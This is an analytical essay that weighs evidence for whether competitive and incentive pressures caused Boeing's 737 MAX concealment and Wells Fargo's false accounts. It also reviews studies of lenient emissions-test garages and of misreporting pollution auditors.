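According to the structural explanation, a new Airbus model threatened Boeing's sales, so Boeing put new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. To attract airlines, it promised that their pilots would not need simulator training. To keep that promise, its staff played down MCAS to the FAA and left it out of the manual. The table lists the House committee's main evidence for each link and grades it by the four process-tracing tests.

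| Link | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Competition led Boeing to re-engine the 737 | An executive's statements in January and August 2011; a press account of a call from American Airlines | Passes a hoop test comfortably |
| Boeing aimed to avoid simulator training | An email of May 2013; the chief project engineer's interview | Nearly decisive that the goal existed; straw in the wind on why |
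| A contract made missing the goal expensive | Southwest Airlines' letter to the committee, July 2019 | Nearly decisive on the term; hoop test on its influence |
| Staff played down MCAS to protect the goal | Minutes of June 2013 | Smoking gun |
| Boeing removed MCAS from the manual for the same reason | An email to the FAA, March 2016 | Straw in the wind |
| Boeing resisted simulator training to save money | Messages of 2017 | Smoking gun |

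Airbus launched the A320neo in December 2010, promising airlines up to 15% better fuel efficiency. The next month James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, told employees that he didn't think Boeing would re-engine the 737 and that the right answer was probably a new small aircraft. American Airlines had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. In the spring of 2011 its chief executive reportedly told his counterpart at Boeing that he was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. On 20 July American announced an order for 260 Airbus aircraft and committed to 100 re-engined 737s. Boeing formally launched the re-engined 737, called the MAX, on 30 August.

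Cost alone does not explain this reversal. One analyst estimated that re-engining would cost about $3 billion and a new aircraft about $10 billion, but the gap was presumably similar in January, when Albaugh still preferred a new aircraft. The evidence for the phone call is weaker, because the committee relied on the New York Times rather than a Boeing document. Albaugh's remark may also have been less candid than it seems. He had a reason to belittle a competitor's re-engined aircraft and, according to an article in the trade publication Leeham News that the committee cites, Boeing already had its own re-engined design in reserve. Competition from Airbus very probably led to the MAX, but American's threat may only have hastened the decision.

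Re-engining the 737 was not reckless in itself. A new aircraft might not have needed MCAS, but it would have had hazards of its own. Regulators grounded Boeing's previous all-new airliner, the 787, in January 2013 after two battery fires.

### The price of simulator training

The FAA uses levels A to E to grade the training pilots need to move between versions of an aircraft. Level B allows computer-based lessons and does not require a simulator. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told committee staff that Level B was a "design objective". In a May 2013 email, Boeing employees limited computer-based training to 16 hours and recognised that MCAS put Level B at risk.

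This does not prove that competition produced the goal, because even a company without a close competitor would like to spare its customers the cost of retraining their pilots for a new version of an old aircraft.

The contract with Southwest gave Boeing a more direct financial incentive to avoid simulator training. In December 2011 Boeing agreed to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the 737 NG. Southwest confirmed the term in its letter to the committee. In January 2017 the airline had 200 firm orders and options on another 191 aircraft, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing $200 million to $391 million.

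Engineers usually experience competition as a general sense of urgency, which is hard to trace afterwards. This contract, by contrast, specified an amount and the condition that would trigger it, and Boeing signed it before making the decisions about MCAS that it is supposed to have influenced.

The contract could have influenced those decisions directly only if the people who made them, or the managers who instructed them, knew about it. Pizza in Motion's *Did Boeing Promise Southwest Millions Of Dollars If 737 MAX Pilots Needed* (2019) quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Rick Ludtke, an engineer who worked on the MAX's cockpit systems, described the promise. So at least one member of the design staff knew about it, but he could have learned of it after the decisions about MCAS were made.

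Boeing may also have offered the term because it had already decided to avoid simulator training and expected never to pay. If so, the contract is evidence of the goal rather than its cause, but it would still have made the goal more expensive to abandon.

The sum was also small compared with the programme's expected profit. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, estimated that Boeing made $12–15 million on each MAX. By March 2017 Boeing had more than 3,600 orders, which would bring in at least $43 billion in profit at that rate, so the most it could have owed Southwest was less than 1% of the total. Boeing had more to lose if other airlines objected to the same training. In February 2015 its chief technical pilot for the 737 warned that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some customers, because there were too few simulators. The contract shows how much one large customer cared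 about training, but Boeing would probably have pursued Level B without it.

### Minutes, manuals and messages

In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. According to the minutes, if they emphasised that it was a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf agreed to the plan. The minutes are the best evidence in the chain, because employees who thought of MCAS as part of Speed Trim would have had little reason to discuss the consequences of calling it new.

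The minutes support only one link, however, because the quoted warning mentions certification and training but not Airbus or Southwest. The 2013 version of MCAS was also weaker than the one on the planes that crashed, so calling it an addition to Speed Trim was less misleading then than it was later.

The training goal also affected equipment. In 2013 an engineer proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator, which calculates the aircraft's speed independently to check the measured speed. The House committee found that managers rejected it because of its cost and because it could jeopardise the plan to avoid simulator training. The committee relied on internal emails and on press reports about a whistleblower's complaint.

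On 30 March 2016 Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the general manager of the MAX programme, approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer further at low speeds. Within hours Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials who approved the request learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash.

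The committee could not tell whether anyone had coordinated the two actions, although their timing suggests that Boeing was hiding the redesign. Later evidence makes coincidence more likely. According to Creamer Media's *Boeing settles 737 Max fraud charge with $2.5bn agreement*, Forkner noticed during a simulator test in November 2016 that MCAS was activating at lower speeds. If he first learned of the change then, he could not have been hiding it in March. His request fits better with Boeing's 2013 plan to treat MCAS as nothing new.

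The FAA provisionally approved Level B training in August 2016 and estimated that it would take about two hours. In March 2017 the chief technical pilot wrote of a simulator requirement, "Boeing will not allow that to happen." That summer he talked an airline out of using simulator training, and in December he boasted to a colleague that he saved the company a "sick amount" of money. These messages are very strong evidence that cost was one of his reasons for resisting simulator training. But he wrote them after the provisional approval, so they don't show what persuaded the FAA.

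A general reluctance to disclose problems is a rival explanation for Boeing's silence about MCAS. In August 2017 Boeing found that, on more than 80% of its MAX aircraft, a software fault had disabled the alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed. Boeing put off the repair until 2020, and drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. The committee did not link that silence to simulator training. The same reluctance may account for some of the silence about MCAS, but it does not explain why employees discussed training at their 2013 meeting.

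### One sensor and ten seconds

Competition explains much less about why MCAS was dangerous. In 2015 a Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". Boeing kept the single sensor, and the committee's summary findings cite no document that gives cost, schedule or training as the reason.

Teal told the committee that when he approved the redesign in 2016, he didn't know that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He has an interest in saying so, but if it is true, he did not knowingly give up a second sensor for financial reasons. His account is closer to what Vaughan called structural secrecy at NASA, where senior people approved work whose risks they could not see.

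After a test flight in June 2016, an engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", except that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up with the aircraft badly out of trim. This was close to what happened in both crashes, yet he did not consider it a danger. Someone who recognised the danger and wanted to hide it would be unlikely to have described it in an email, so this exchange supports engineering error over concealment.

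The evidence about pilots' reactions is more ambiguous. Boeing expected pilots to counter a false activation, and federal guidelines assumed they would respond within four seconds. A manufacturer with no competitors could have relied on the same guidelines and made the same mistake. In November 2012, however, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four of the authorised employees knew of it. The committee found no evidence that anybody told the FAA, though the rules didn't require anyone to do so.

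An engineer might have dismissed one slow reaction as unusual, while an employee who wanted to protect Level B had a reason to keep quiet about it. The documents fit both explanations about equally well. Investigators could better distinguish them by checking how Boeing handled bad simulator results for systems that did not affect training.

Boeing also did not repeat its failure analyses after the redesign, and schedule pressure could explain that omission. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and in 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours of avionics testing to save money. In 2018 a factory supervisor warned that production pressure was harming quality. These facts show that the programme was under pressure, but the committee did not connect any of them to the missing analyses in its findings.

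### Whether disclosure would have saved the aircraft

The counterfactual claim is that if Boeing had been open about MCAS, the FAA would have required training that would have prevented the crashes. A lawyer for victims' families writes in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the families proved this in court, where they had to show that Boeing's deception had harmed the people aboard.

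The claim holds only if the FAA would have required more training, the training would have covered a false activation, and the crews would then have recovered. If each step was 80% likely given the steps before it, the claim would be 51% likely, which is below the ATSB's 66% standard for a single link.

The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS misfired on the same aircraft with a different crew. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told them to cut the electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. Pilots could therefore recover if somebody recognised the problem in time, which suggests that training would have helped.

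The second crash is harder to attribute to Boeing's omission of MCAS from the manual, because Boeing sent airlines a message describing the system on 10 November 2018, four months before the Ethiopian crew lost control. The written description was evidently not enough, either because it never reached the crew or because reading about a failure is poor preparation for one. Simulator practice might have prevented the crash, so Boeing's resistance to training explains it better than the missing manual entry does.

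A second sensor would probably have prevented both crashes without any action by the pilots, provided that MCAS shut itself off when the two sensors disagreed. The reliance on one sensor is therefore the design decision with the clearest effect on the deaths, and competition explains it poorly. Competition may still have contributed by discouraging a closer look at MCAS, but that is a further causal step that needs its own evidence.

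### Two technical pilots

In January 2021 the Justice Department (2021) charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. It put the case on hold under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it meets certain conditions. JD Supra (2021) lists payments of about $2.5 billion, made up of a $243.6 million penalty, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the families of crash victims.

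Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. The deception concerned the range of speeds at which MCAS could operate, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. A senior department official told reporters that Boeing's employees "chose the path of profit over candor", as quoted in NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe into 737*.

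That account is compatible with the House committee's but much narrower. The committee's account began with Airbus in 2010 and included executives, engineers and the FAA, while the prosecutors concentrated on what two employees knew and did not pass on. Settlements tend to be narrow because prosecutors want an offence they can prove and companies prefer that the blame stop below their senior managers. The admitted offence did not include executives, but this is therefore weak evidence that they played no part.

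An unnamed source told reporters that Forkner was one of the two pilots, according to Creamer Media. His lawyers have said he did not mislead regulators, the Deccan Herald reported. A federal jury reportedly acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

Forkner's acquittal contradicts Boeing's admission less directly than it may seem to. Boeing made the admission on its own behalf when it settled, and it did not prove anything against Forkner. To convict him, jurors had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that he had knowingly deceived someone. Jurors do not give reasons, so the acquittal could mean that they thought him honest, that they thought his colleagues had withheld information from him, or only that they found the evidence insufficient.

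The structural claim is that anyone in Forkner's job would have been more likely to play down MCAS because Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training. Forkner could have been guilty and still have acted under that pressure. If he was innocent because nobody had told him plainly about the redesign, the fault would lie in how Boeing shared information, which is also a structural cause.

Pressure can also make an aircraft less safe without any deception for a jury to consider. In 2013 Boeing asked the FAA to exempt the MAX from having a modern system that shows pilots warnings in order of importance. Boeing argued openly that installing one would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA accepted this, so cost clearly influenced the decision. The committee thought such a system might have reduced the confusion in both cockpits.

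Investigators can test the structural claim by checking whether people other than Forkner behaved the same way. Several employees took part in the 2013 plan. In September 2016 Boeing gave its whole technical pilot team an award for its work on the Level B training. Forkner left the company in 2018. In January 2019, after the Lion Air crash, other Boeing staff told the FAA that the reasons for removing MCAS from the training manual were still valid, and asked that pilots be required only to read about it. This is good evidence that the attitude did not depend on Forkner, though by then Boeing also had a legal reason to defend its earlier decisions.

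### The end of the criminal case

The 2021 agreement was due to expire in January 2024. Two days before that date, a panel came off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. In May, the Justice Department determined that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal.

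Prosecutors dropped the demand for a guilty plea in May 2025, after President Trump returned to office. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) puts the new deal at $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety and quality. O'Connor dismissed the charge that November because he believed he had no authority to refuse. According to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". The Fifth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal on 31 March 2026 and declined in May to rehear the case, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

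The criminal case against Boeing therefore ended without a trial, and no judge in it made findings about the company's motives, as Barbier did about BP's. Civil suits may still bring out more documents. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* describes one family's claim for damages as Boeing's "most evidence-packed trial yet". The most useful new records for testing the structural explanation would show when the designers of MCAS learned of the promise to Southwest and why they chose to use one sensor.

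## Sales targets at Wells Fargo

Boeing's promise to Southwest tied money to one decision by a regulator. The sales targets at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, applied to tens of thousands of branch employees every working day, and the pressure to meet them varied by place, month and year. If the targets caused staff to open false accounts, there should have been more false accounts where and when the pressure was greatest.

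Most of the evidence comes from the *Sales Practices Investigation Report*, which Wells Fargo's independent directors published in April 2017. Their law firm, Shearman & Sterling, held 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents, and the consultancy FTI analysed the bank's data.

### Targets, rankings and false accounts

The Justice Department said the bank told investors that selling more products to existing customers was its "primary strategy". In the Senate Banking Committee's *An Examination of Wells Fargo's Unauthorized Accounts and the Regulatory Response* (2017), a senator recalled that the chief executive, John Stumpf, set a goal of eight products per customer in a 2010 letter to shareholders because eight "rhymed with great". That reason does not suggest that a competitor forced the number on the bank.

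Leaders of the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, turned the strategy into annual sales targets, which they kept raising until 2013. They called the targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to succeed. Regular reports ranked managers, and some managers rang their branches several times a day. The bonuses were small. Early in 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Staff who fell short risked a poor review, and many feared for their jobs.

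Some employees met their targets by opening accounts without asking the customer. An account often earned full credit only if someone put money in it, so they briefly moved money there from the customer's existing account or deposited their own. Investigators call this simulated funding.

The best-known figures appear in the *Consent Order* (2016) issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. Wells Fargo settled without admitting or denying the CFPB's findings. For May 2011 to July 2015, the bank's own analysis identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit card applications that "may not have been authorized". These are counts of suspicious patterns, and the CFPB concluded only that staff had opened hundreds of thousands of deposit accounts and applied for tens of thousands of cards without authorisation. But the analysis left out earlier years,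 and prosecutors later described millions of bogus accounts and unwanted products between 2002 and 2016, according to InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo pays $3 billion to settle federal probes*.

The bank dismissed roughly 5,300 employees over these practices between January 2011 and March 2016, but even this number is uncertain. Internal counts that include resignations add up to about 5,600 for 2011 to 2015 alone, and there are two figures for 2014, 1,293 and 1,327.

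### The 1% explanation

In November 2013 Stumpf asked how many people the bank was dismissing for sales misconduct, and was told about 1,000 a year, or 1% of the Community Bank's staff. He and Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division, took this as good news because it seemed to mean that 99% were behaving properly. In May 2015, after the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank, Stumpf wrote to a colleague, "This is not systemic."

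The 99% figure is weak evidence about the cause because we would expect a figure like it under either explanation. Even if impossible targets were driving people to cheat, the bank would probably not catch and dismiss most of its staff in any one year. The 1% is also an annual rate, and staff turnover was high. At least 30% of staff left each year from 2011 to 2015, and 41% left in one twelve-month period. One in every 30 to 40 people who left had therefore been dismissed for sales misconduct, and these were only the people the bank caught. In Stumpf's favour, the count included minor offences, such as claiming credit for a referral that never happened.

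If the dismissed employees had opened all 2.1 million suspicious accounts, they would have opened an average of nearly 400 each. Either a large share of those accounts were genuine or many other employees were opening them too.

The two explanations make different predictions about where and when misconduct should occur.

| | If a few dishonest employees were to blame | If the targets were to blame | What happened |
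|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | Similar rates everywhere, unless some regions hired badly | Higher rates where pressure was greater | Higher rates in California and Arizona |
| January, when daily targets rose | No change | More bad accounts | Customers funded fewer of their new accounts |
| 2007 to 2016 | Steady, or falling as offenders left | Rising with the targets, then falling | Rose until late 2013, then fell |
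| Staff turnover | Problem shrinks as the bank removes offenders | Problem continues among new staff | Problem continued |

### Place, month and year

California accounted for 27.9% of allegations between April 2007 and March 2016, but it also had many branches, and per employee it was only among the top five states. Simulated funding was more concentrated. California and Arizona had considerably more suspected cases of it per employee than other states through 2013.

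The directors connected this pattern to aggressive regional managers. Arizona's head took her region from last to first in the sales rankings within two years, and told a subordinate to consider the "opportunity costs" of insisting that customers fund every account. But the directors did not compare how hard each region's targets were. They relied largely on witnesses' descriptions of pressure, given after everyone knew which regions had the worst records. Their closest evidence on difficulty came from several regional leaders, who thought the West Coast had more misconduct partly because head office expected its unusually fast sales growth to continue.

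The transfer of Shelley Freeman, a manager who pushed hard for sales, provides a rough experiment. She ran the bank's Los Angeles operations until 2009 and then moved to Florida. Customers in Los Angeles put money into a smaller share of their new accounts than customers elsewhere until 2009, and a larger share afterwards. In Florida the share had fallen to about 71% by September 2012, compared with 77% for the whole division. The sales pressure seems to have moved with her. But Wells Fargo had just merged with another bank, Wachovia, and was introducing its sales methods to Wachovia's branches, so the quality of new accounts in Florida might have fallen under any manager.

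No simple explanation fits Los Angeles well. It became the centre of simulated funding after its funding rate had improved, and FTI found the same improvement when it excluded the suspected fakes. Some employees later said they had faked deposits because the bank gave credit only for funded accounts, so a rule meant to improve quality may have changed how people cheated.

Harsh managers were part of how the bank passed its sales targets down to staff. Tolstedt held up the head of Arizona as a model, and the bank sent other regional leaders to study her methods. This counts against a third explanation that also fits Freeman's transfer, that the fault lay with a few harsh managers.

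January allows a better comparison, because the staff, managers and branches were mostly the same as in December. From 2003 the bank ran a campaign called Jump into January, with higher daily targets. In every year from 2008, the funding rate in January was below the monthly average. The number of dishonest employees does not rise each January, so it does not explain the drop. But customers may have less money to deposit after Christmas, and an unfunded account is not necessarily unauthorised. The same figures from a bank without a January campaign would help to show whether the campaign or the season caused the drop.

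The evidence on timing is better for the rise in misconduct than for the fall. Allegations rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, and nearly tripled per employee. Some of this increase may reflect better detection, since a new team began searching the data for violations in 2011. But the share of accounts left unfunded, which did not depend on detecting misconduct, also roughly doubled, from about 10% in 2005 to more than 20% in 2012.

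Leaders lowered the targets slightly for 2013 and again for 2014, and allegations fell to 958 by the first quarter of 2016. But allegations were still rising during 2013, after the first cut, perhaps because the targets remained too high to meet. The Los Angeles Times exposed the practices in October and December 2013, and the bank then paused its proactive monitoring into early 2014. Either the exposure or the pause could have reduced the number of allegations. Suspected simulated funding, which consultants identified from account records, also fell steadily after the third quarter of 2013, so the misconduct itself probably declined. Fear of exposure could have caused that decline as easily as lower targets.

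Staff turnover is the strongest evidence against the 1% explanation. Each year the bank was removing about 1,000 offenders and replacing at least 30% of its staff, yet the problem grew until 2013. For the explanation to hold, the bank must have been hiring dishonest people at an increasing rate. Inexperience is a more plausible alternative explanation, because many new recruits had little training. The targets should also have driven honest people away. The bank did lose slightly more of its staff each year than its peers did (33% of tellers against 28%, and 27% of personal bankers against 23%), but the difference is too small to be strong evidence.

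Offenders also clustered in particular branches. In 2002, investigators found that almost an entire branch in Colorado had been cheating, and in 2011 the bank dismissed 13 people from one branch in California. Such clusters would almost never occur if 1% of employees were dishonest and scattered at random, but they could occur if colleagues faced the same target or learned to cheat from each other.

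### What staff said and what they did

Shearman & Sterling read 1,341 records of investigations that had ended in a dismissal or resignation between 2008 and 2016. Most of the employees had admitted misconduct, and they frequently blamed sales pressure but seldom mentioned bonuses. Only nine cases included an accusation that a district manager had explicitly ordered misconduct, though junior staff often said that their branch managers had directed it. The lawyers did not choose the records at random, and they deliberately overrepresented managers.

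These statements are weak evidence by themselves, because a banker who had cheated out of greed would also prefer to blame the pressure. The employees' actions are stronger evidence. Many moved customers' money only long enough to earn sales credit, whereas a thief would have kept it, and some deposited their own money. Others changed customers' phone numbers so that the bank's satisfaction surveys could not reach them. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts, and the manager's husband had 21. This behaviour makes sense only for someone trying to score well on the bank's measurements, so it is close to a smoking gun for the link between those measurements and the misconduct.

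An internal investigator had reached the same conclusion in August 2004, long before the scandal. The investigator reported that annual cases of sales cheating had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680, and that staff felt they could not meet their goals honestly. Their incentive to cheat, the investigator wrote, was "based on the fear of losing their jobs". The investigator recommended reducing or dropping the targets, and noted that two similar banks had dismissed far fewer people after changing their sales incentives. Hindsight cannot have shaped this memo, and the other banks' experience is some evidence that cheating would have been less common without the targets.

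It is less certain whether fear or money mattered more. The directors thought fear did, but could not establish how many people had lost their jobs for missing targets. The CFPB wrote that employees had cheated both to meet goals and to earn bonuses. Regulators later alleged that managers had threatened to transfer people to a branch where someone had been shot and killed, according to InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo regulator punishes leaders who created culture of fear*. Daily sales figures could help separate the two motives. People afraid of dismissal would tend to stop cheating once they reached the minimum, while people who wanted bonuses would tend to stop just above nine, 11 or 13 sales.

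### Why the dismissals reassured managers

Many senior people knew about the dismissals and saw them as proof that the bank's controls worked. In December 2013 the internal auditors rated the system for detecting sales misconduct "Effective", because it found offenders and the bank then dismissed them. By this reasoning, a rise in dismissals could never be evidence against the targets. The auditors had also approved the bonus plans in 2012, after reading the plan documents but without interviewing any bankers.

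The bank's structure made the pattern harder to see, much as structural secrecy had at NASA. Lawyers handled each dismissal as a separate legal risk, and the personnel department could not combine its records. But some information was deliberately withheld. In May 2015 the board's risk committee asked for the total number of dismissals. Tolstedt's presentation mentioned 230, from one investigation, although the bank had counted 1,229 for 2013 and 1,293 for 2014. Emails suggest that her risk officer, with her support, had argued for removing the 1% figure from the draft.

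Several managers inferred a common cause. Employment lawyers began to do so around 2011, and in 2012 a personnel team advised Tolstedt's staff to stop raising the targets. That October, Matthew Raphaelson, who set the targets, told the chief risk officer that he kept in mind the investor Charlie Munger's saying that "high goals increase the percentage of cheating".

The false accounts added little to these executives' sales figures. FTI found that removing every unfunded or suspicious account would have lowered the bank's main sales measure, which stood at 6.16 products at the end of 2013, by at most 0.04. However, the executives believed that easing the targets would also reduce genuine sales. One witness said Tolstedt was "scared to death" that ending the January campaign would hurt the whole year's figures. Tolstedt and Raphaelson treated the regional leaders' complaints as attempts to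 negotiate easier goals. They probably did not want false accounts, but they accepted a growing risk of them to keep the targets.

### The directors and the regulators

The directors had reasons to favour this account. They published their report two weeks before shareholders voted on whether to keep them, and an adviser to investors had recommended voting against all four directors who oversaw the inquiry, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017). One of the four chaired the board's risk committee. By then the bank had abolished the targets and Tolstedt had left, so the board had little to lose by blaming both. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, wrote that the report had "failed miserably". FTI also relied on data from the bank, and Tolstedt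 declined to be interviewed.

These limits matter most for the report's conclusions about the board. The directors wrote that nobody had identified sales practices to them as a noteworthy risk before 2014, yet by their own account such cheating had appeared in papers for the board's audit committee since at least 2002. Their conclusions about branch staff are more reliable because regulators with the power to compel evidence reached similar ones. In January 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its final decisions against three former executives after a 38-day hearing before a judge. It found that thousands of employees had engaged in misconduct under pressure to meet unreasonable goals. The OCC was examining many of the same events and people, so its findings are only partly independent confirmation, but the executives had the chance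 to contest the evidence.

The later findings differ more on how long the misconduct lasted and what senior people knew. The directors thought Tolstedt had probably withheld information to deal with the problem on her own terms. The Justice Department's *Wells Fargo Deferred Prosecution Agreement* cited the role of some senior leaders in "causing and/or allowing" the conduct. In February 2020, the bank agreed to pay $3 billion and accepted a statement of facts covering 15 years, according to the Justice Department's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*. Reg Report's *$17 Million Fine Assessed Against Former Head of Well Fargo's Community Bank* (2023) reported that Tolstedt settled with the OCC for $17 million in 2023. Stumpf, who had insisted in 2015 that the problem was not systemic, told OCC investigators that it had been systemic since the early 2000s, according to InvestmentNews' *Ex-Wells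 Fargo leaders face $59 million in fines over scandals*.

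## Competition and incentives measured across many firms

The Wells Fargo comparisons were all within one bank, where every branch had sales targets. To measure how much a pressure changes behaviour across many firms, economists have studied garages that inspect cars, auditors who measure factory pollution, and the owners of nuclear reactors.

Each of these studies estimates an average effect, which is the difference between how often firms misbehave under a pressure and how often the same firms would have misbehaved without it. Nobody can observe the second rate, so each study estimates it from a comparison group. The first used garages with fewer neighbours, the second used firms chosen by lottery, and the third used reactors that stayed with their old owners. The estimate is less reliable if the comparison group differs from the firms under pressure in other ways that affect misbehaviour.

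### Garages that want repeat customers

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to carry them out. It fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete by charging less for the test. They compete on quality instead, and owners of polluting cars most want a pass. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined whether competition leads garages to pass cars that should fail.

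The proposed mechanism is that a driver whose car fails can take the repair work and next year's test to another garage. This is easier where there are more garages nearby, so a garage with close competitors has more to lose by failing a car. The test fee matters little compared with the repair work. The car website Edmunds estimated service and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee at over $2,200 a year, and garages typically make a gross margin of about 50% on such work.

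Some of these links have direct support. Drivers whose vehicles failed a test were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year, and drivers in general were less likely to return when there were more garages nearby. Garages pay their inspectors by the hour, and earlier research found that inspectors who change jobs adopt the pass rate of their new garage. Leniency therefore seems to depend more on the garage than on the individual inspector, as a structural explanation requires.

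The researchers obtained records of 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They counted how many other garages stood within 0.2 miles of each one, about two city blocks, and found an average of 1.6. After adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood, they found that each additional nearby garage was associated with a rise of 0.089 percentage points in the pass rate. Because 93% of cars passed anyway, that rise amounts to about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

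These records show passes and failures but not fraud. Pass rates could also differ because people in crowded districts look after their cars better, or because mechanics there learn tricks from each other. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked for groups in which customers' threat to leave should matter more or less. The table shows the results, some of which combine two of their published estimates.

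| Group | Expected effect of the threat to leave | Change in pass rate per extra neighbour (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Garages open to the public | Some, because customers can go elsewhere | +0.09 |
| Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles | None, because they have no customers to lose | −0.82 |
| Cars from 1996 to 2000 | Larger, because false passes are easier | +0.25 |
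| Cars from 2001 onwards | Smaller, because false passes are harder | About 0 |
| Garages in their first year | Larger, because they need to win customers | +0.29 |
| Established garages | Smaller | +0.07 |
| Luxury cars | Smaller, because their owners seldom switch garages | −0.06 (statistically indistinguishable from 0) |
| Other cars | Larger | +0.11 |

The difference between older and newer cars arises because the test rules are looser for older ones. An inspector reads faults from the car's computer. A mechanic can erase them beforehand, but this also resets several self-checks, which the car completes only after a good deal of driving. The rules let cars from 1996 to 2000 pass with two of these checks incomplete, and newer cars with only one, so erasing the faults worked more often on the older cars.

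Better-kept cars in crowded districts could explain a higher overall pass rate, but would not easily explain why the effect disappears for luxury cars and for cars built after 2000. The comparison by build year is less decisive than it looks, because it covers all older and newer cars instead of only those built just before and after the rule changed. Older cars fail more often, so garages have more opportunity to be lenient with them regardless of the rule.

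At garages that test only their own vehicles, such as those of the police or a university, the pass rate fell with each extra neighbouring garage, by about nine times as much as it rose at other garages. These garages have no customers to lose, so competition should not affect their results. The fall counts against the idea that crowding alone makes garages lenient, but it also suggests that something besides competition affects pass rates in crowded districts. City vehicles may get heavier use, for example. If private cars there also suffer more wear than the adjustments capture, the main estimate is too low, but other influences might make it too high.

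Bennett and colleagues concede that they cannot definitively call the effect causal, because garage owners choose where to open. For example, garages might cluster where drivers already expect an easy pass. Only an experiment that placed garages at random would fully remove this doubt.

The effect is also small compared with the likely amount of cheating. The researchers calculate that if no garage had had a neighbour within 0.2 miles, at least 39,000 more tests would have failed, in addition to the roughly 1.96 million of the 28 million that did. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently pass between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail. At those rates, garages would have given between 490,000 and 1.96 million false passes, and nearby competition would explain only 2% to 8% of them. The true share may well be higher, because the earlier studies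 covered an older test that was easier to cheat on, and because drivers will travel more than two blocks for a pass. Still, garages without close competitors probably cheat as well, because an old car that passes stays on the road and needs repairs that garages can charge for.

### Auditors whom the polluter pays

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the kind of experiment that was missing in New York. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the plant chooses and pays. An auditor who reports the truth about a dirty plant may lose the client. Most of the plants were textile factories, where a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants paid about 24,000 on average. The researchers inferred that some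 auditors were not taking all the measurements they reported.

Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to this rule and chose about half by lottery for a new system. A lottery makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody has measured, so a later difference between them is probably due to the new system. It had four parts:

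- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

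The engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system, where the checks had no effect on anyone's pay. The results for soot and dust from boiler chimneys show how auditors had been misreporting. Auditors reported 93% of plants within the legal limit, and 73% in the band between 75% and 100% of it. The engineers found only 19% in that band and 59% above the limit. If plants had been cutting their pollution just enough to comply, the engineers' readings would have clustered in that band too.

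Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant under the new system than at one under the old. This is good evidence that the arrangements mattered more than the auditors' character. It also rules out the hypothesis that higher fees made firms honest just by making them richer, since firms with the extra income still misreported at plants under the old system.

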